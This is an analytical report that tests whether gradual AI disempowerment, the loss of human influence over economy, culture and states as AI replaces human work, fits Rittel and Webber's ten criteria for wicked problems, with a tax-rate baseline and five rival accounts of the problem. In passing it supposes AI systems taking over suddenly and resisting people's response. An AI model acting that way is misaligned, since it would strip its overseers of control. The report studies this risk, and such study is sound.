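# Is gradual AI disempowerment a wicked problem? A test against Rittel and Webber's ten criteria

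## The ten criteria and the risk they are applied to

A wicked problem is a social problem with no definitive statement and no recognisable solution. The term comes from Horst Rittel, who taught the science of design at the University of California, Berkeley. In 1973, he and the city planner Melvin Webber gave the idea its standard form by listing ten properties that separate wicked problems from "tame" ones, such as an equation or a chess problem. Jan Kulveit and five co-authors set out the idea of gradual disempowerment in January 2025. They argued that as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human labour and judgment, people could gradually, and in the end irreversibly, lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state, without any AI system seizing power.

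If nobody can state a problem fully or tell when it is over, extra money and talent may bring little progress on it. People deciding where to put their effort would therefore want to know first whether gradual AI disempowerment fits Rittel and Webber's criteria. Because "wicked" is easily applied to any large and unpleasant problem, the comparison has to start from what Rittel and Webber, and then Kulveit and his co-authors, argued.

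### American planning and the word "wicked"

By the early 1970s, American planners, engineers and public-health officials had paved the streets, housed nearly everyone, piped clean water into almost every building and all but ended the most dreaded diseases. Yet the people they served were protesting, in the courts and in the streets, against highway routes, urban renewal and the conduct of welfare agencies. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) argue that this was because the professions had already solved the easy problems. Hardly anyone disputes that a town needs sewers, so experts only have to work out how to build them cheaply. The problems that remained were about who would benefit and who would bear the burdens, and a country of many groups with different values had no single answer to them.

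The favoured tool of the time was systems analysis, a method from the military and space programmes that divides a project into phases: understand the mission, gather information, analyse it, and work out a solution. The method needs explicit goals, and in the 1960s American institutions tried to define them. Charles Hitch, writing for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, urged analysts in 1960 to examine their objectives as critically as their models. President Eisenhower's Commission on National Goals published *Goals for Americans* the same year. Government agencies then tried to install PPBS, a planning and budgeting process that required them to state the outcomes they wanted and cost the means of reaching them. Rittel and Webber report that successes were rare. They trace the failure partly to the structure of society, where the output of one system is an input to the next. A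 repair at one point can cause worse trouble at another, and it is often unclear where the trouble started.

Rittel used the term "wicked problems" several years before his paper with Webber, in a Berkeley seminar run by the systems theorist C. West Churchman. Churchman (1967) reported it in *Wicked Problems*, an editorial in *Management Science* that Raisio, Puustinen and Vartiainen (2018) identify as the first reference to wicked problems in the academic literature. The editorial defines them more loosely than the later ten criteria do, as social problems that nobody has formulated well, with confusing information, many decision makers whose values conflict, and ramifications that are hard to follow through the whole system.

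Churchman also objected that specialists in operations research, the mathematical study of decisions, tended to solve one piece of a wicked problem and leave the rest to a manager. He compared this to taming only an animal's growl, which may lead bystanders to think a dangerous animal is safe. He proposed that it is morally wrong to tame part of a wicked problem but not the whole. He expected many of his colleagues to find this ridiculous, because they had been trained to attempt only what was feasible. He suspected that even an honest warning to the manager would not be enough, because a large computer program and months of expensive data collection give the impression that most of the work is done.

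Rittel and Webber presented an early version of their argument to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in December 1969, and their Berkeley working paper of November 1972 already had the title of the published article. They kept a milder form of Churchman's moral, writing that it is objectionable for a planner to treat a wicked problem as a tame one, or to tame it too early. They use "wicked" in a sense close to "malignant", "vicious" (as in a vicious circle) and "tricky" (like a leprechaun), and don't mean that the problems are evil.

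### Tame problems, wicked problems and the list

Rittel and Webber's examples of tame problems are solving an equation, working out the structure of an unknown chemical compound and forcing checkmate in five moves. In each case the task is clear, and so is whether someone has completed it. Neither is clear for a wicked problem. They put "nearly all public policy issues" in this class, and give as examples the location of a freeway, the adjustment of a tax rate, the content of a school curriculum and the response to crime. They write that such problems are never solved, "only re-solved—over and over again".

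The table lists the ten criteria in their original order. For criteria 2, 3, 4 and 10, Rittel and Webber give a general contrast with science or games but no particular case from public policy.

| | Criterion, in paraphrase | Rittel and Webber's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody can state the problem definitively, because every statement of it already implies a remedy. | Poverty may mean a weak economy, poor skills, bad health or much else. |
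| 2 | There is no stopping rule: nothing in the problem shows that the work is complete. | A chess player knows when a problem is solved; a planner stops when time, money or patience runs out. |
| 3 | Solutions are good or bad, not true or false. | Chemists can check a proposed formula; the parties to a plan judge it by their interests and values. |
| 4 | There is no immediate and no ultimate test of a solution. | A plan's later repercussions may outweigh its early advantages. |
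| 5 | Every solution is a one-shot operation, with no chance to learn by trial and error. | Nobody can build a freeway to see how it works and then easily correct it. |
| 6 | Nobody can list all the possible solutions or all the permissible moves. | Against street crime a city might disarm the police, repeal laws or give free loot to would-be thieves. |
| 7 | Every wicked problem is essentially unique. | A city building a subway should not simply copy San Francisco, whose commuters may have other habits. |
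| 8 | Every wicked problem can pass for a symptom of another problem. | Street crime may be a symptom of moral decay, of poverty or of wealth. |
| 9 | Several explanations fit the problem, and the choice among them determines the remedy. | Street crime may come from too few police, too many police or too many guns. |
| 10 | The planner has no right to be wrong. | Scientists escape blame for a hypothesis that others refute; planners answer for the effects of their actions. |

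Some later summaries word the third criterion as "better or worse". The original heading is "good-or-bad", and "better or worse" appears only in the explanation beneath it, alongside "satisfying" and "good enough". The difference is small, but the later wording makes it clearer that people can rank remedies even when they cannot prove one correct.

Much of the list depends on the reasoning behind the first criterion. Suppose an analyst traces part of the poverty problem to poor mental health services. The remedy is then to improve those services. If they are poor because a district lacks community centres, the remedy is to build centres, and if the centres exist but treat people badly, it is to train their staff. Identifying each cause also identifies a remedy, so a complete statement of the problem would require listing every conceivable remedy in advance. There is also no stopping rule,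 because understanding the problem and solving it are one activity and the chains of cause and effect have no end, so a planner can always do more of both.

The one-shot criterion applies when an action is irreversible and its consequences are long-lasting. A freeway meets both conditions, and so does an experimental curriculum, whose effects last into the pupils' adult lives. Attempts at correction pose a new wicked problem rather than restoring the starting point.

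Street crime gets the most careful treatment, because Rittel and Webber use it to show how policy argument differs from scientific argument. Scientists reject a hypothesis if the effect it predicts does not occur under the specified conditions. A city that blames crime on a shortage of police might hire more officers, then see arrests rise and offences rise too, but slightly more slowly than national income. Supporters of the plan can point to the arrests. They can also claim that crime would have risen faster without the new officers, that an unusual influx of criminals spoiled the result, or that the effects need more time. Rittel and Webber attribute this freedom to two other criteria on their list, that the problem is essentially unique and that nobody can run a rigorous experiment on it. The ten criteria are therefore not independent. A way of running real trials on a social problem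 would both weaken the one-shot criterion and leave less room for rival explanations.

In discussing symptoms, Rittel and Webber warn about small steps. An analyst can always describe a problem at a higher level, where it is broader and harder to act on, or at a lower level, where action is easy but may make the higher-level problem worse. Their example, the closest in the 1973 paper to the worry about AI, is the computerisation of an administrative process. Costs fall and the work gets easier, but the smoother process also makes the organisation's structure harder to change, and the people who control the information gain power that may deter anyone from altering their role later.

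In the paper's closing pages, Rittel and Webber find no theory that identifies the best state of society or the best distribution of what it produces. They recall that a few years earlier, almost all Americans had accepted full employment, high productivity and plenty of consumer goods as a strategy that benefited everyone. Pollution had since made many people wary of more manufacturing, and payments in place of wages to the poor, students and the retired were forcing people to revise what "employment" meant. They argue that experts cannot settle such questions, because an expert is also a player in a political game, with a private vision of the good.

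Rittel and Webber list "at least ten" properties of wicked problems but do not say how many a problem must have to count as wicked. Some scholars reject the concept altogether, as *Problematizing ‘wickedness’* does on philosophical and practical grounds. This report therefore judges separately whether each criterion holds, holds in part or fails. Meeting the criteria would show little if setting a tax rate also met them, since governments manage to set tax rates, so the report uses that task as a comparison. A criterion is distinctive of gradual disempowerment if it holds more strongly there than for setting a tax rate, and common otherwise.

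### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Most accounts of catastrophe from AI involve a sudden takeover, in which one very capable system, or several working together, outmanoeuvres the people meant to control it. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the version of the argument written for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2025, describes a route to catastrophe that requires no sudden takeover and no plan by any machine. The argument has six claims.

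1. The economy, culture and states are large societal systems that broadly serve people today, though nothing in their nature guarantees it.
2. Two things keep these systems serving people: explicit control, as when people vote or choose what to buy, and the systems' own need for human labour and thought.
3. As AI takes over that labour and thought, both weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
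4. The systems already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more powerfully than people ever did.
5. The systems depend on one another, so drift in one can worsen drift in the others.
6. Enough drift in all of them would leave people with no effective influence over their future and no way to regain it, which would be an existential catastrophe.

The argument depends most on the second claim. Kulveit and his co-authors use the term implicit alignment for the tendency of societal systems to serve people because those systems depend on them. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' wages has a reason to keep those citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content, whatever its rulers think of them. A firm that needs workers must pay them. These effects arise without a vote and continue between elections.

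The third claim is that explicit control would weaken too, even though a law could preserve the right to vote long after office jobs were gone. Consumers have influence only if they have money to spend, and most people get their money from work. Votes also have less influence if the government no longer needs anything from voters. The plain-language summary of *Position* gives the example of a state that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits, and so would have little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented.

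An obvious objection is that new technology has usually made people better off. Kulveit and his co-authors accept this record but doubt that it will continue with AI. They argue that growth benefited people because thriving economies, states and cultures needed them, and that AI is unusual in offering a more competitive substitute in almost every role at once, including decision making, art and companionship. They expect competition to push managers and officials to reduce human involvement, and those who resist to be replaced by those who do not. The disagreement is over how much of past progress came from the need for human labour and how much from votes, laws and shared values. It cannot be settled cleanly from history, because every economy and state so far has depended on people.

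The harm comes in two degrees. Relative disempowerment means that people stay well off but lose their share of influence. Suppose people receive 60 units of income in an economy that produces 100. AI then multiplies output tenfold, to 1,000, while people's income doubles to 120. People are richer on average, but their share of income has fallen from 60 per cent to 12. If influence over firms, media and legislation follows money, people have lost most of their influence during a boom, when few would be looking for a loss. Absolute disempowerment means that people can no longer secure even basic needs. Kulveit and his co-authors think the process could reach this point, and even end in human extinction, because human flourishing takes substantial resources and a civilisation that does not need people has no strong reason to set those resources aside.

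The fifth claim, that the three systems are linked, helps explain why people might not notice and stop disempowerment, since a safeguard in one system can fail under pressure from the other two. Citizens who want to keep their economic position may turn to the state for protection, which makes them depend on the state more. Companies that profit from replacing workers have the motive and the growing wealth to influence legislation and public opinion the other way. If they succeed, they replace more workers and grow wealthier still. AI may also give the state unprecedented influence over culture, and citizens whose opinions the state can shape will find it harder to organise against the state or the companies. Cultural change then affects what people buy and how they vote.

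Kulveit and his co-authors argue that making each AI system obey its designers would not be enough, because a perfectly obedient system can still replace a worker and its owner can still lobby. They suggest ways to measure and slow gradual disempowerment, but concede that no one has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping it.

The argument as a whole is a hypothesis about the future. The first two claims describe the present, the next three describe mechanisms that may or may not prove strong, and the last is a forecast. A sceptic could accept the mechanisms and still expect the drift to stop well short of catastrophe. Rittel and Webber could point to freeways that cities had already built, but nobody can inspect a completed case of gradual disempowerment. The ten criteria can therefore apply only to the problem as Kulveit and his co-authors describe it. A close fit would not make the forecast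 more likely, nor would a poor fit make the problem less dangerous. An asteroid on course for the Earth, for example, would be dangerous but fairly tame by Rittel and Webber's standards, because the task would be clear and success would be unmistakable.

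## Surveys and earlier applications of the criteria

Most public problems are hard to classify as wicked or not, and Rittel and Webber left no procedure for doing so. They named and explained each property but did not say what evidence would show that a problem lacks it. This hardly mattered for nearly thirty years, because few people used the term. Scopus, a database of academic publications, lists fewer than ten papers a year on "wicked problems" from 1973 to 2001. By 2017 there were more than 200 a year, and writers had applied the label to subjects as different as software design and urban poverty.

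Political scientists use Giovanni Sartori's 1970 term "conceptual stretching" for words that lose meaning as they come to cover more cases. A test of gradual disempowerment could easily stretch "wicked problem" further. Earlier attempts to use the criteria show how that happens and how to avoid it.

### Food policy and the missing coding rules

Researchers who sort cases into categories usually write coding rules, instructions precise enough that two people working separately will classify a case the same way. The ten criteria have no such rules, and food policy is a good example of the trouble this causes.

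Food policy can be read as failing the first criterion and coming close to failing the third. People disagree about genetically modified crops and about how strictly to regulate food safety, but nearly all of them could accept that the problem is how to grow enough safe and nutritious food for a growing population. There is also something like a true solution, which is that everyone has enough to eat. But food policy can also be read as meeting both criteria, because someone who distrusts modified crops, or who wants food to come from nearby, will not agree that supplying enough calories solves the problem. Two readers may agree on every fact about food and still differ over how much disagreement it takes before a question stops being clear, and Rittel and Webber set no threshold.

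Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *AI Must Become Planet-Centered, Not Just Human-Centered*, takes the second side on a neighbouring subject, classifying AI-driven precision agriculture as fully wicked. In this kind of farming, software decides how much water, fertiliser and pesticide each part of a field gets. Agribusiness sees efficiency in it, smallholders see displacement and ecologists see a loss of biodiversity, while its effects on soil and farm ownership over decades are poorly understood. The two sides differ partly because feeding people and modernising farms are separate tasks, and an analyst's choice of task can change whether a subject counts as wicked.

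Whether a problem counts as wicked also depends on how many of the criteria it has to meet. If all ten are required, very few problems would qualify. A looser test could rely on family resemblance, where members of a class share enough features without any one of them being compulsory, or could treat a single property, such as the lack of a clear solution, as essential. Either version would include almost everything governments do, since most policies have unintended consequences and most social problems have more than one plausible cause.

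### What policy experts think

Without such rules, one option is to ask people who know the problems. An expert survey published in 2015 by the Quality of Government Institute at the University of Gothenburg did this in a few of its questions. Specialists in politics and government rated how wicked, or at least how hard to manage, they found environmental problems, social policy problems and policy-making in general. The ratings were around 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly above the midpoint. Environmental problems scored no higher than social policy problems, although writers on the subject often treat climate change as the model of a wicked problem. The ratings also differed little between world regions.

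It is unclear what a rating of 4.5 measures. The experts seemed to think that policy-making in general involved many wicked problems, which suggests that some of them took "wicked" to mean "difficult". But a problem can be very hard to manage and still have a clear statement and a recognisable solution, as landing a spacecraft on a comet does.

Peters and Tarpey (2019), in *Are wicked problems really so wicked?*, surveyed policy experts about the attributes of wicked problems. The experts saw few, if any, policy problems as having all of them, whereas Rittel and Webber classed nearly all public policy issues as wicked. If a problem must have every attribute to count as wicked, then either the experts are missing some attributes in the problems they work on or Rittel and Webber applied the term too broadly.

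A survey cannot show which of those two possibilities is correct, because it records only what experts believe, and experts can be wrong about whether a policy is reversible or testable. Still, a rule under which experts count almost no problems as wicked is little help in deciding whether a new problem is wicked. Peters and Tarpey similarly find the concept of little use for strictly sorting problems, but think that knowing which attributes a problem has can still help people understand it and design a remedy.

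### Two objections to the list

Some critics doubt that even the separate attributes are very useful. In *The wicked, wicked problems*, the philosophers Arrhenius and Roussos first object to the contrast between tame and wicked problems. They think the "tame" problem is a simplified picture of engineering, which Rittel and Webber seem to treat as a description of science in general. Arrhenius and Roussos cite Turnbull and Hoppe's 2019 paper *Problematizing 'wickedness'* on this point.

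In practice, science is less clear-cut. One of their examples is equilibrium climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. It is a technical quantity, but how researchers model it affects later results of great moral and political importance, so a disagreement among modellers takes on some of the complexity of a political one. Newman and Head question the same boundary in *Wicked tendencies in policy problems*. They examine three cases in which scientific knowledge is central and argue that any policy problem, technical or social, can show wicked tendencies.

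The objection also applies to social science. Rittel and Webber wrote that the search for a scientific basis for social policy was "bound to fail". Arrhenius and Roussos doubt that this was true even in 1973. They point to the decades of research since then on the causes of social problems and the effects of policies, including the field experiments on poverty for which Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee shared a Nobel prize in 2019. If people call a problem wicked partly because they underestimate what social scientists can find out, fewer problems are wicked than they suppose.

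This seems right, but it weakens some criteria much more than others. It greatly weakens the tenth, because an engineer whose bridge collapses has no more right to be wrong than a city planner does, even though bridge design is among the tamest problems in public works. It barely affects the third, because a good experiment can show what a benefit payment does to people's incomes and health, but not how much taxpayers owe to the poor. The sensible response is to judge each criterion by what researchers can do today and to disregard obstacles that have since disappeared.

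The second objection is that the list is too vague to classify anything. Arrhenius and Roussos call it a hodgepodge of truisms, general features of decision-making and points that later research has overtaken. Depending on how broadly the list is read, either all societal problems are wicked or almost none are. Other scholars have tried to repair it with shorter lists, several of which have been cited hundreds of times, so readers often cannot tell which definition of "wicked" a writer had in mind. Arrhenius and Roussos conclude that "wicked" is only a dramatic label, with no clear conditions for its use and no clear consequences for research or policy.

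Anyone who wants a yes or no on whether a problem is wicked has no good answer to this, and the usual reply is to grade the problem instead. *Beyond wickedness in policy problems* (ANZSOG, 2026), a summary from the Australia and New Zealand School of Government of a paper by Claudio Lazo, Andrea Kerstens and Angela Greco, describes a scheme that grades problems on two dimensions. System complexity is high when many parts affect one another through feedback, and stakeholder divergence is high when the people involved differ in their values, knowledge and power.

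The examples all come from the COVID-19 pandemic. Delivering food to vulnerable people during a lockdown was low on both dimensions. Allocating hospital resources was complex, though people broadly agreed on the aim. Remote-work policy had manageable dynamics but involved much disagreement. Protecting the public's mental health was high on both. A single crisis therefore contained problems of all four types, and calling the whole pandemic "wicked" would not have helped anyone work out how to deliver food.

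Grading makes disagreements smaller and easier to locate, though some vagueness remains because somebody still has to decide what counts as high. Two people who disagree about whether gradual disempowerment is wicked may find that they agree on nine of the criteria and differ only over whether a government could reverse its mistakes, which they can investigate.

### How writers have applied the idea to AI

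Several authors have already applied Rittel and Webber's idea to AI. Their conclusions count as evidence only to the extent that their methods could have shown that a problem was not wicked.

*The Wicked Nature of AGI* (Doker, 2025) is the most direct precedent. It applies all ten criteria to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match or surpass people across many domains. Doker assumes from the introduction that AGI has the characteristics of a wicked problem and uses the criteria to show why governments need flexible, adaptive rules for it. This approach gives Doker no reason to conclude that a criterion doesn't apply.

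Doker argues that AGI meets the first criterion, having no definitive formulation, because scholars do not agree on what "general" or "intelligence" means, and cites the psychologist Howard Gardner's theory that people have several distinct intelligences. But disagreement over a word's meaning does not satisfy the criterion. Rittel and Webber claimed that nobody can state a wicked problem fully without already having its remedies in mind, and a tame problem can also contain a badly defined word. Chemists, for example, work out the structures of organic compounds without a settled definition of "organic". Doker gets closer to Rittel and Webber's idea in observing that people who see AGI as an engineering problem will look for better computation, while people who see it as an ethical one will try to align it with human values.

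Doker's use of the stopping rule has a similar problem. Rittel and Webber meant that a planner cannot tell when the planning is complete, but Doker locates part of AGI's wickedness in its potential to evolve with no natural end-point. These mismatches may arise because AGI is a technology. A technology has no solution to be good or bad, so the criteria fit it only after some adjustment.

Gruetzemacher (2018) applied the theory of wicked problems to AGI in *Rethinking AI Strategy and Policy as Entangled Super Wicked Problems*, presented at a conference on AI, ethics and society seven years before Doker stated that nobody had yet done so. The paper lists Rittel and Webber's ten properties but relies mainly on four others, which Kelly Levin and colleagues proposed in 2007 to describe climate change. A problem is "super wicked" if time is running out, no central authority is in charge of it,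 the people trying to end it are also causing it, and decision makers favour short-term benefits despite strong evidence of later harm.

Gruetzemacher applies the four qualities to AGI, military AI and job losses from automation, the last of which is closest to gradual disempowerment. The evidence on job losses is an estimate that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation within two decades, the lack of any intergovernmental body for the issue, the economic incentives to automate, and the short-sightedness of consumers and politicians. Gruetzemacher concludes that all three problems have all four qualities, sometimes on thin evidence. For example, to show that time was running out on AGI, Gruetzemacher cites a survey in which most experts expected it within 100 years.

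Gruetzemacher's analysis was also unlikely to produce a "no". It begins by sorting AI policy problems into three classes and describes every class as wicked or super wicked, which leaves no class for a problem that is important but tame. The lowest class, which includes making algorithms accountable, contains only "traditional" wicked problems, but the paper separates it from the others by the size of its effects on society, which is not one of the four qualities.

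Gruetzemacher repeats the management scholar John Camillus's view that the ten properties are an aid to judgment and not a set of tests, which raises a difficulty for anyone using the original list. Unlike with a chemical test, different people can apply the properties to the same problem and reach different answers. But Rittel and Webber introduced them as distinguishing properties, and a property cannot distinguish wicked problems from others if every problem has it or if no evidence could count against it.

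*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) concludes that some of its problems are not wicked. The problems come from AI2050, a research programme funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, and range from overcoming AI's technical limits to working out what it means to be human once AI exists. Garfinkel, who wrote the discussion of wickedness, finds that the technical problems fail at least one criterion, because researchers agree on how to test whether a new system overcomes an old limitation. The problems that involve human values, such as aligning AI with human goals and governing it well, are better candidates, because they have no stopping rule and people judge a solution by how well it fits their values. For example, a democrat would see a tool that helped voters hold a government to account as progress, while someone who wanted surveillance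 to protect a ruling elite would see it as a setback.

The distinction between technical and value-laden problems is useful, and gradual disempowerment is mostly value-laden. Leech and colleagues' overall verdict is less convincing. They claim that "suitably realistic and precise versions" of the ten problems are not wicked, and add that saying so keeps open the possibility of solving them. But almost any problem becomes tame if an analyst can first restate it more precisely. "How can people keep their influence over the economy?" might become "How can a government keep wages above half of national income?", which has an obvious stopping rule and leaves out most of what worried Kulveit and his co-authors. Churchman complained about this in 1967. The method can almost always lead to the conclusion that a problem is not wicked, whereas Doker's had no way to reach that conclusion.

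The diagnostic in Pérez-Ortiz avoids both faults better than the other three. In an appendix, Pérez-Ortiz restates Rittel and Webber's ten properties and says that the more of them a problem has, the more deeply researchers must change their methods. Pérez-Ortiz then grades problems by two questions from the political scientists Matthijs Hisschemöller and Rob Hoppe: whether anyone understands the causes, and whether the people affected agree on the goal. Each combination of answers has a worked example.

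- Turning the turbines of a wind farm to produce the most energy is not wicked at all. The physics is well understood, the aim is clear, and operators can measure the result and turn the turbines back.
- Using cameras and AI to plan patrols against poachers works as intended, but the cameras also record local people, who may not share the conservationists' goals.
- Predicting how a coral reef will respond to restoration is the reverse case, with a goal that most people share and causes that scientists understand poorly.
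- Precision agriculture has both difficulties, and its links to trade, land ownership and food supply make each of them worse.

Here the "no" and the two intermediate answers come with reasons that a reader can check. The placements are still one author's judgment, and a wind farm is an easy case to exclude. Applying the diagnostic to ordinary government business that nobody finds alarming would be more informative. Gruetzemacher mentions one such case, tax reform, in passing as an example of a wicked problem, but never compares it with AI.

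### Rules for the verdicts

These attempts suggest that the problem being tested must stay the same from one criterion to the next. In this report, the problem is how people can keep effective influence over the economy, culture and states as AI takes over their labour and judgment. AGI is a different subject. A single indicator such as the wage share is only part of the problem, and the whole could still be wicked even if that part is tame.

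This report also uses the 1973 wording of each criterion, with Rittel and Webber's explanation of it, because later paraphrases tend to be easier to satisfy. Under the fourth criterion, a solution to a wicked problem has neither an immediate nor an ultimate test. Gruetzemacher lists only the lack of an immediate test, and Doker explains the criterion as difficulty in measuring whether a solution works. A pension reform meets both weaker versions, even if actuaries can test it forty years later by comparing what it paid with what it promised.

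A criterion holds if it fits the problem as a whole. It holds in part if it fits only some societal systems or some kinds of remedy, or if only half of its wording applies. It fails if the evidence clearly contradicts it. The table states in advance what would count against each criterion, so that a criterion can fail. It then applies the same standard to setting a tax rate.

| | Criterion | What would count against it | Setting a tax rate |
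|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No definitive statement | People could agree on the problem before they had any remedy in mind. | In part: the task is to choose a number, but people disagree about what the tax is for. |
| 2 | No stopping rule | A recognisable state of affairs would end the work. | Holds: governments return to the rate in budget after budget and stop at a deadline. |
| 3 | Good or bad, not true or false | Evidence could prove a remedy correct whatever people valued. | Holds: economists can estimate who pays, but not whether that is fair. |
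| 4 | No immediate and no ultimate test | A measurement could settle whether a remedy had worked. | In part: receipts are soon known, while effects on investment take years and stay in dispute. |
| 5 | One-shot operation | Governments could try a remedy, learn from it and undo it cheaply. | In part: a later budget can restore the old rate but cannot reopen a firm that closed. |
| 6 | No list of solutions | Someone could write down the options. | Fails: a rate is a number within a known range. |
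| 7 | Essentially unique | Earlier cases would give reliable guidance. | In part: other countries and earlier years offer close but imperfect comparisons. |
| 8 | Symptom of another problem | No deeper problem would lie behind it. | Holds: a shortage of revenue may come from weak growth, evasion or high spending. |
| 9 | Several explanations | Evidence could single out one explanation. | Holds: people can blame a disappointing result on the tax or on the economy. |
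| 10 | No right to be wrong | Decision makers would not have to answer for honest mistakes. | Holds: taxpayers bear the cost of an error and can vote the government out. |

To illustrate the ninth row, suppose a government taxes 100 billion of profits at 20 per cent and collects 20 billion. It raises the rate to 25 per cent, expecting 25 billion, but collects 24 billion, so taxable profits must have fallen to 96 billion. Opponents conclude that the higher rate drove business away and want to cut it, while supporters blame a recession and want to keep it. Comparisons with other countries may narrow the disagreement, but each side can reply that those economies were different.

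On this reading, the tax rate, which Rittel and Webber chose as an example, meets five of their criteria fully, four in part and one not at all. This agrees with what the experts told Peters and Tarpey. It also gives a baseline for interpreting the verdicts on gradual disempowerment. If gradual disempowerment fully meets the one-shot criterion, the fit is distinctive, because a tax rate meets it only in part. Where a tax rate fully meets a criterion, a fit is normally common, and calling it distinctive requires a specific reason, such as a kind of harm that no later election could repair.

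The comparison is most useful for criteria that are very hard to fail. People can trace almost any problem to a deeper one, so the eighth criterion, taken alone, would count in favour of calling almost any problem wicked. It counts for much less once the problem is compared with setting a tax rate, which also meets it.

A tax rate is a deliberately undemanding comparison. Fewer features of gradual disempowerment would stand out next to climate change, which also unfolds slowly across many countries. But few people doubt that climate change is unusually hard, so a finding that gradual disempowerment is equally hard would still be informative.

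There is no total score because the criteria overlap, so a sum would count some difficulties twice. It would also give the same score to a problem whose solutions nobody can list and a problem that nobody can undo.

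## Theory: can the problem be stated definitively?

For Rittel and Webber, a definitive statement of a problem contains everything a skilled solver needs to understand and solve it. For a chess problem, the position of the pieces and the words "mate in five" are enough. Wicked problems have no such statement, because each supposed cause implies a remedy. With poverty, for example, nobody knows which facts to collect without some idea of what to do with them.

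If the first criterion fits gradual disempowerment, the people who worry about it should describe different problems, each implying its own remedy. If the ninth fits as well, evidence will not settle which description is right. The published theories are a good place to check because they are the most deliberate attempts to state the problem.

### Five accounts of what goes wrong

The best-known account, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025, longer version), attributes the problem to a loss of implicit alignment. It argues that the economy, culture and states will serve people less well once they no longer need people's work. But the remedies it suggests do not all address that cause, and each implies a different statement of the problem. A progressive tax on revenue from AI would address a lack of income, while a rule that people must oversee important decisions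 would address a lack of authority. AI delegates that represent people's interests and keep up with other AI systems make sense if the problem is that people are too slow to compete.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh starts from harms instead of dependence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises her account, then criticises it. In her account, manipulation by AI assistants, digital and biological security threats, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and infringements of rights each do limited damage. Together they weaken institutions until a chain of events that a healthier society might have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

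Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, describe an economy of automated firms. Firms automate to work faster, then find that deals also go through faster with other automated firms, so they come to trade mainly with one another. Eventually they form a closed loop that supplies its own materials, buys its own products, and has no commercial reason to protect people.

Other writers doubt that there is a separate problem here. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by a career-advice organisation, lists the objection that advanced AI will help people deal with these difficulties, provided they avoid the other risks from AI. The real problem would then be incomplete alignment, meaning that individual AI systems do not reliably pursue what their users intend. The profile also directs readers to an interview with the researcher Tom Davidson on how AI could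 let a tiny group seize power. Davidson discusses coups, which are sudden, but a few owners or officials could also gather power slowly as AI replaces the people whose cooperation they used to need.

For each account, the last column of the table gives an observation that would count against it. These observations follow from the supposed causes, but the writers did not propose them as tests.

| Formulation | Supposed cause | Implied remedy | What would count against it |
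|---|---|---|---|
| Lost implicit alignment | The economy, culture and states stop needing people's labour and thought. | Keep these systems dependent on people, or strengthen voting and other explicit control to compensate. | States or firms that no longer need people go on serving them well for decades. |
| Accumulating harms | Many moderate harms wear institutions down. | Reduce each harm and help institutions recover. | Institutions recover fully between shocks while harms from AI multiply. |
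| Automated firms | Firms run without people trade mainly with one another. | Limit how much of a firm or supply chain can run without people. | Highly automated firms still live on sales to people, and their owners can still redirect them. |
| Incomplete alignment of individual AI systems | AI systems fail to warn and help their users. | Make each system honest, loyal and widely available. | People with honest, capable AI advisers see the loss coming and still cannot stop it. |
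| Concentrated power | A few people control the AI that replaces everyone else. | Spread control over AI and place checks on those who have it. | Owners and rulers lose influence along with everyone else. |

Suppose a bank replaces its loan officers with an AI system, and ten years later small family businesses find it hard to borrow. An investigator who suspects lost implicit alignment will ask how much of the bank's income still comes from ordinary households. One who suspects accumulating harms will ask what else has gone wrong for the same businesses. The other three will ask, respectively, whether the bank now lends mostly to automated firms, whether the directors learned from the system what was happening, and who owns the bank. All five could be competent and honest and still gather evidence that hardly overlaps, as Rittel and Webber would expect.

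If all five causes operate at once, a government might try to apply every remedy, and some of them can be combined. For example, tracking how much income and how many decisions remain with people would be useful under any of the five accounts.

Other remedies conflict with each other. If lost dependence is the cause, it makes sense to require human approval of important decisions. But *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, warns that it could be a "grave mistake" not to hand over control to aligned AI, which might handle complex challenges better and so increase people's effective control. Similarly, limits on automated firms need an authority strong enough to police every large company, and anyone who fears concentrated power would see that authority as part of the danger. A government choosing among these remedies has to decide which cause matters most.

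### Whether aligned AI would be enough

If aligning individual systems were the whole problem, the other four formulations would be distractions, and researchers could concentrate on work that many of them already do. The case for this view is fairly strong. With honest and capable AI advisers, a firm's directors would learn that it was drifting away from their wishes, and voters would learn which policies were reducing their influence. Both could act while they were still in charge. Owners have good reason to want honest advisers, since a director gains nothing from a system that conceals what the company is doing.

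*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that by the time an AI takeover or a coup is visible, it may be too late to respond, and the AI systems or people behind it will resist. Gradual disempowerment gives people time to understand it, and powerful AI could help them respond unless it was severely misaligned. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment*, on the discussion site LessWrong, also preferred working directly on the assumptions whose failure would be catastrophic over attempting something "systemic".

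However, good advice may not give people much control. 80,000 Hours imagines a corporate board that tries to overrule its AI systems and sees the share price plummet, because the AI had a far better business strategy. Nobody has deceived the directors, who know that they are giving up control and that keeping it would lower the share price.

An adviser can help someone choose among the available options, but competition with other people and firms may have removed the good ones. If five countries in an arms race each had a loyal AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, but they might also devise cleverer threats or draft agreements so complicated that no government would dare to sign them. The claim that alignment is enough depends on collective problems getting easier as everyone becomes more capable, and nobody has shown that they do.

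People also use "aligned" in two senses. In the first, an aligned system does what its user wants. The claim that alignment would prevent gradual disempowerment is then testable, and a case like the imagined board would count against it. In the second, an aligned system preserves humanity's influence over the future. That makes the claim true by definition, but an engineer couldn't work out from this definition what to build.

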